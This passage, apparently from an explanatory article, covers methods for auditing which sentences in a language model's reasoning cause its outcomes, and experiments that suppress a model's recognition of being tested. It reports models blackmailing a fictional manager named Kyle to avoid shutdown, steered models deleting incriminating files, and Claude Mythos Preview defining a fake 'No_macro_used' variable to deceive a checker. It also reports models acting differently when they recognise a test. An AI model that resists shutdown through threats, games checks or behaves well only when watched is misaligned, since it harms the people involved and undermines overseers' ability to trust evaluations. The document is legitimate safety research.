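In step 3, they judge similarity of meaning with a separate network, as Pona and colleagues did, and count two sentences as different if their similarity is below the median for the whole dataset.

Suppose the answer is 19 in 80 per cent of the continuations that keep a sentence, and 20 in the rest. When the sentence is removed, half of the continuations start with a paraphrase of it, and 80 per cent of those still reach 19. Only 30 per cent of the other half do. If we include the paraphrases, the answer is 19 in 55 per cent of continuations and the divergence is 0.16. Excluding the paraphrases gives a divergence of 0.58, which better reflects the effect of removing the idea.

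Bogdan and colleagues applied this to 20 pieces of reasoning that the same 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote on ten hard mathematics problems. They chose problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, so that the answers had room to change. Sentences that made a plan, or that expressed doubt and reconsidered, influenced the answer most. Calculations made up about a third of all sentences but mattered less, although they had appeared to matter most under the older method of forcing an immediate answer.

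In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplies five digits by four to get 20, which overlooks a leading zero. The chance of a correct answer falls steadily from the sixth sentence to the twelfth. In the thirteenth, the model decides to convert the number to decimal first, and the chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rises sharply. The calculations that follow are necessary, but the model nearly always carries them out once it has chosen this plan.

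Bogdan and colleagues compared the method with another, in which they blocked later text from attending to a given sentence and measured how the model's predictions changed. The two methods' results were positively correlated for 19 of the 20 texts, but the average correlation was only 0.20. Part of the disagreement may arise because blocking attention measures direct effects, while regenerating the text also includes indirect ones. Bogdan and colleagues call the work preliminary and note that their measure doesn't fully handle answers the model could reach by several routes.

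### Sentences that come back

A model can also restore an idea that a researcher has removed. If it writes a removed plan again two sentences later, the answer stays the same and the plan looks unimportant, much as a backup head can hide the effect of an ablation.

Macar and colleagues use a resilience score to measure how persistently a model returns to an idea. They remove a sentence, let the model continue, and find the new sentence most similar to the one they removed. If the two are similar enough, they cut the text at that point and let the model continue again. The score is the number of rounds until the idea no longer returns. They then recompute the removed sentence's importance using only continuations in which the idea never returns.

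Macar and colleagues tried this on a fictional scenario from earlier work at Anthropic. A model that handles a company's email learns that a manager named Kyle will shut it down at five o'clock and that he is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him. Macar and colleagues took 20 such responses from each of four open models and continued the reasoning 100 times from each sentence.

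Statements about survival, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove, usually after one to four rounds. Removing them hardly changed how often the model used blackmail, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the threat had more influence. Macar and colleagues conclude that the survival statements are more likely to be rationalisations than causes.

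The result for planning sentences is partly true by definition. A blackmail email has to include text that resembles a plan to blackmail Kyle, so continuations that never contain such text will contain little blackmail, whatever causes the blackmail. The result for survival statements is more convincing, because the models kept producing blackmail even when those statements never returned.

This result still concerns only the sentences the model writes. The prompt tells the model about the shutdown, and a tendency to avoid shutdown could affect the outcome without appearing in the text. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect this, and they do not regard their finding as definitive. Removing the threat of shutdown from the prompt would test the effect of the threat itself, which is a different and equally important cause.

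### Why handwritten replacements mislead

Researchers can also insert a sentence rather than remove one, for example to see whether doubt would stop the blackmail. In one case, Macar and colleagues inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this" just after the model had written that only Kyle could start the shutdown. The model continued with the details of Kyle's keycard without addressing the doubt.

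They compared such sentences with ones the model had written itself. To get these, they let the model continue many times from the same point and selected the continuations whose next sentence expressed doubt. Sentences that were handwritten or copied from other models or contexts had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. The model's own sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail.

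Any difference between the effects of handwritten and sampled sentences must come from their wording, because a language model has no record of who wrote the text in its context. If a researcher typed exactly the sentence that the model would have sampled, the probabilities of the continuations would be the same. Handwritten sentences mislead because they often don't fit the preceding text, so the model ignores or corrects them. The same problem arises when researchers set a model's activations to values that no text produces.

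The immediate reactions differed less than the final outcomes. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored 24.5 per cent of handwritten sentences and 11.4 per cent of its own, but it changed its plan about equally often (64.7 and 67.4 per cent). The plans it adopted after its own sentences must have been more likely to avoid blackmail.

### Reasons in a hiring decision

Macar and colleagues also used this method to look for the reasons behind biased hiring decisions. They had Qwen3-8B evaluate résumés for an information technology job, using prompts by Karvonen and Marks. For each résumé and each version of the candidate's name, they generated 500 pieces of reasoning and continued each one once from every sentence. One continuation gives little information about a single sentence's effect, so they grouped similar sentences and averaged the change in the chance of an interview after each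 kind.

Remarks that a candidate was overqualified strongly reduced the chance of an interview, and remarks about unrelated skills, such as speaking Spanish, often reduced it too. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99 per cent of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the outcome. A search based only on correlation with rejection would have ranked this sentence near the top.

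Sentences that improved a candidate's chances appeared somewhat more often for Black women than for White men, which matches the direction of the bias Karvonen and Marks found. In a separate statistical model, the choice of sentences accounted for an average of 77.5 per cent of the difference in decisions between the two groups, though the result was significant for only five of the eight résumés. So the bias may be visible in which qualities the reasoning discusses, even if the reasoning never mentions race or gender.

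### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Developers test whether a model will do something harmful by giving it a fictional opportunity, such as a chance to delete evidence. If the model recognises the test, its good behaviour may not carry over to real use. Anthropic decided not to publish Claude Haiku 4.5's full results for the scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, because the model so often wrote that it was in a test. Willison quotes this explanation from the system card, Anthropic's published report on the model's abilities and safety.

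Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes an attempt to find out how the model would behave if it did not recognise that it was being tested. The researchers looked for directions in the activations that might represent this recognition. They took ten from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, each responding to a particular kind of content. These ten had labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Fictional content and entities". The researchers computed four more from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", by subtracting one prompt's activation from the other's. They then steered the model away from each direction in turn, at every token.

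| Test | Responses that mentioned a test | Harmful actions, unaltered | Harmful actions with suppression | Harmful actions by the older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 opportunities for misconduct | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to about 9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

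Every direction made the model mention tests less often in the first set of scenarios, but only some led to harmful actions. As a control, Anthropic steered along ten random features with the same strength. This had a smaller effect on mentions of tests and led to no harmful actions, so a strong disturbance alone can't explain the results.

The control is incomplete, though, because the random directions matched the strength of the ten features but not that of the four directions derived from pairs of prompts. Anthropic didn't standardise the lengths of those four directions. The researchers also adjusted the strength to get the largest effects they could without making the text incoherent, so the highest figure in each row is closer to a worst case than to an estimate of the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

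Anthropic also acknowledges that a direction could combine recognising tests with behaving ethically, so that suppressing one would suppress the other. It considers this unlikely because neither the prompts nor the features refer to good or bad conduct. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about whether it should. Anthropic suggests that the steering may have made it act without considering the ethics, or may have damaged its reasoning. In another example, the steered model used data marked "DO NOT USE" while writing that this violated the policy. This behaviour is harder to explain as confusion.

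Steering away from a direction also does more than remove recognition of a test. In the second example's setting, a conversation with an auditing model, steering applies the full push in the opposite direction even to a response that shows no sign of recognising the test. The experiment then tests how the model behaves when its activations point unusually strongly toward a real situation. One of the paired prompts also describes the alternative to a test as a conversation with a user, although the first set of scenarios contains no user.

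Evidence from unaltered responses avoids these problems. Anthropic sampled ten responses to each of the 100 scenarios from an earlier version of the model. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of four of the features predicted which would be harmful only slightly better than chance. Recognition therefore seems to account for a small part of the variation. Anthropic adds that this effect need not involve strategic deception, since recognising a test might just remind the model of its ethical principles.

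### Later models

The system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 include the same kind of experiment. For Opus 4.6, suppressing the recognition of tests led to "modest increases" in some forms of misbehaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this finding in *Claude Opus 4.6* and agrees that recognition wasn't yet distorting the results much.

Anthropic used a better control for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. It derived the random directions from pairs of prompts, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station", just as it derived the three directions for recognising tests. Suppressing the recognition of tests made misbehaviour moderately more common in conversations with an auditing model. The largest effect was on cooperation with harmful requests from users. Effects on deception, seeking power and self-preservation were limited, and the steered model still misbehaved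 less than the unaltered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran the experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview, so the final model could differ.

It also used a tool that translates activations into sentences to look for cases where the model recognised a test without saying so. In the auditing conversations, 7.6 per cent of the model's turns showed signs of recognising a test, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4 per cent were ambiguous. In records of programmers using the model inside the company, the figure was about 0.3 per cent.

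Newer models still often recognize tests. Anthropic describes this recognition as significant in Claude Mythos 5, which doesn't always put it into words. Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests considerably more often than its predecessors, although Anthropic has seen "only modest behavioral effects" so far. An outside critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that Anthropic underestimates recognition, and that many of its automatic judges belong to the same family as the models they judge and may share their assumptions.

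Researchers can check the method on models whose behaviour in tests is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trains models to act differently under evaluation. If suppression makes such a model behave in a test as it does elsewhere, researchers have more reason to trust the method on models whose hidden tendencies are unknown.

### Rates and single transcripts

Whether these audits reach Pearl's third level depends on how the model picks its tokens.

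| Audit | Choice of tokens | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Young's hints | Temperature zero | How each answer would have differed without the hint |
| Transplanted reasoning and removed sentences | Fresh noise | How often each outcome follows |
| Suppression in Claude Sonnet 4.5's scenarios | Temperature zero | How each response would have differed with the steering |
| Suppression in conversations with an auditing model | Sampling | How average behaviour changes |

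The two audits at temperature zero give counterfactuals for individual responses, although their results appear as rates. The others are interventional. For example, when Bogdan and colleagues regenerate a text from its thirteenth sentence onward, they keep the first twelve sentences but draw new sampling noise for the rest.

Safety tests at temperature zero can miss harmful actions. Suppose that at one decisive point a model chooses a harmful action with probability 0.1 and a harmless one with probability 0.9. At temperature zero it will always choose the harmless one, but users who receive sampled text will see the harmful one in a tenth of cases. Finding no harmful actions in 100 scenarios at temperature zero therefore doesn't show that sampled responses would be equally safe.

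Noise replay could show how a sampled response would have changed under an intervention. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview was required to avoid macros but used them anyway, and defined an unused variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The tool that translates activations into text produced phrases about deceiving a checker. Anthropic didn't test whether the representations behind these phrases affected the output. With the weights and the saved noise, the company could suppress those representations just before that line and generate the rest with the same noise, to see whether the variable would still have appeared. It would also have to repeat the replay with random directions suppressed, in case any disturbance would have removed the line.

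Rates can sometimes answer such a question without a replay. Suppose that, starting from the same point, fresh continuations contain the variable 60 per cent of the time without suppression and 15 per cent with it. Then, however the sampler works, the variable would have disappeared under suppression from at least three quarters of the texts that contained it, because at most 15 of every 60 could still contain it. If suppression lowered the rate only to 50 per cent, we could conclude only that the variable would have disappeared from at least a sixth of them. Replay is most useful when someone needs to explain one incident and the rates don't settle it.

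Replay would also need less computation. The reasoning texts in *Thought Anchors* average 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Generating 100 continuations from every sentence of one text would take about 30 million tokens, if the continuations are about as long as the text they replace. Macar and colleagues describe the computation required as the main limitation of their approach. One replay from each sentence would take about 300,000 tokens. The saved generator states for the whole text would be about 67,000 integers. But if nobody saved them, the researcher would have to infer the noise and replay many versions, which would cancel much of the reduction in computation.

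Exact reproduction is the harder requirement. If rounding changes one token in 10,000, about a third of replays of a text this long will diverge from the original even without an intervention. A researcher should therefore replay the unaltered model first and continue only if it returns the original text.

Long reasoning also makes a replay harder to interpret. If replacing a sentence changes the outcome, the cause may be misaligned noise, as in Captain Maeve's story, rather than the missing idea. One could check by replacing the sentence with several paraphrases. If the paraphrases change the outcome as often as removing the idea does, the replay gives no evidence that the idea mattered.
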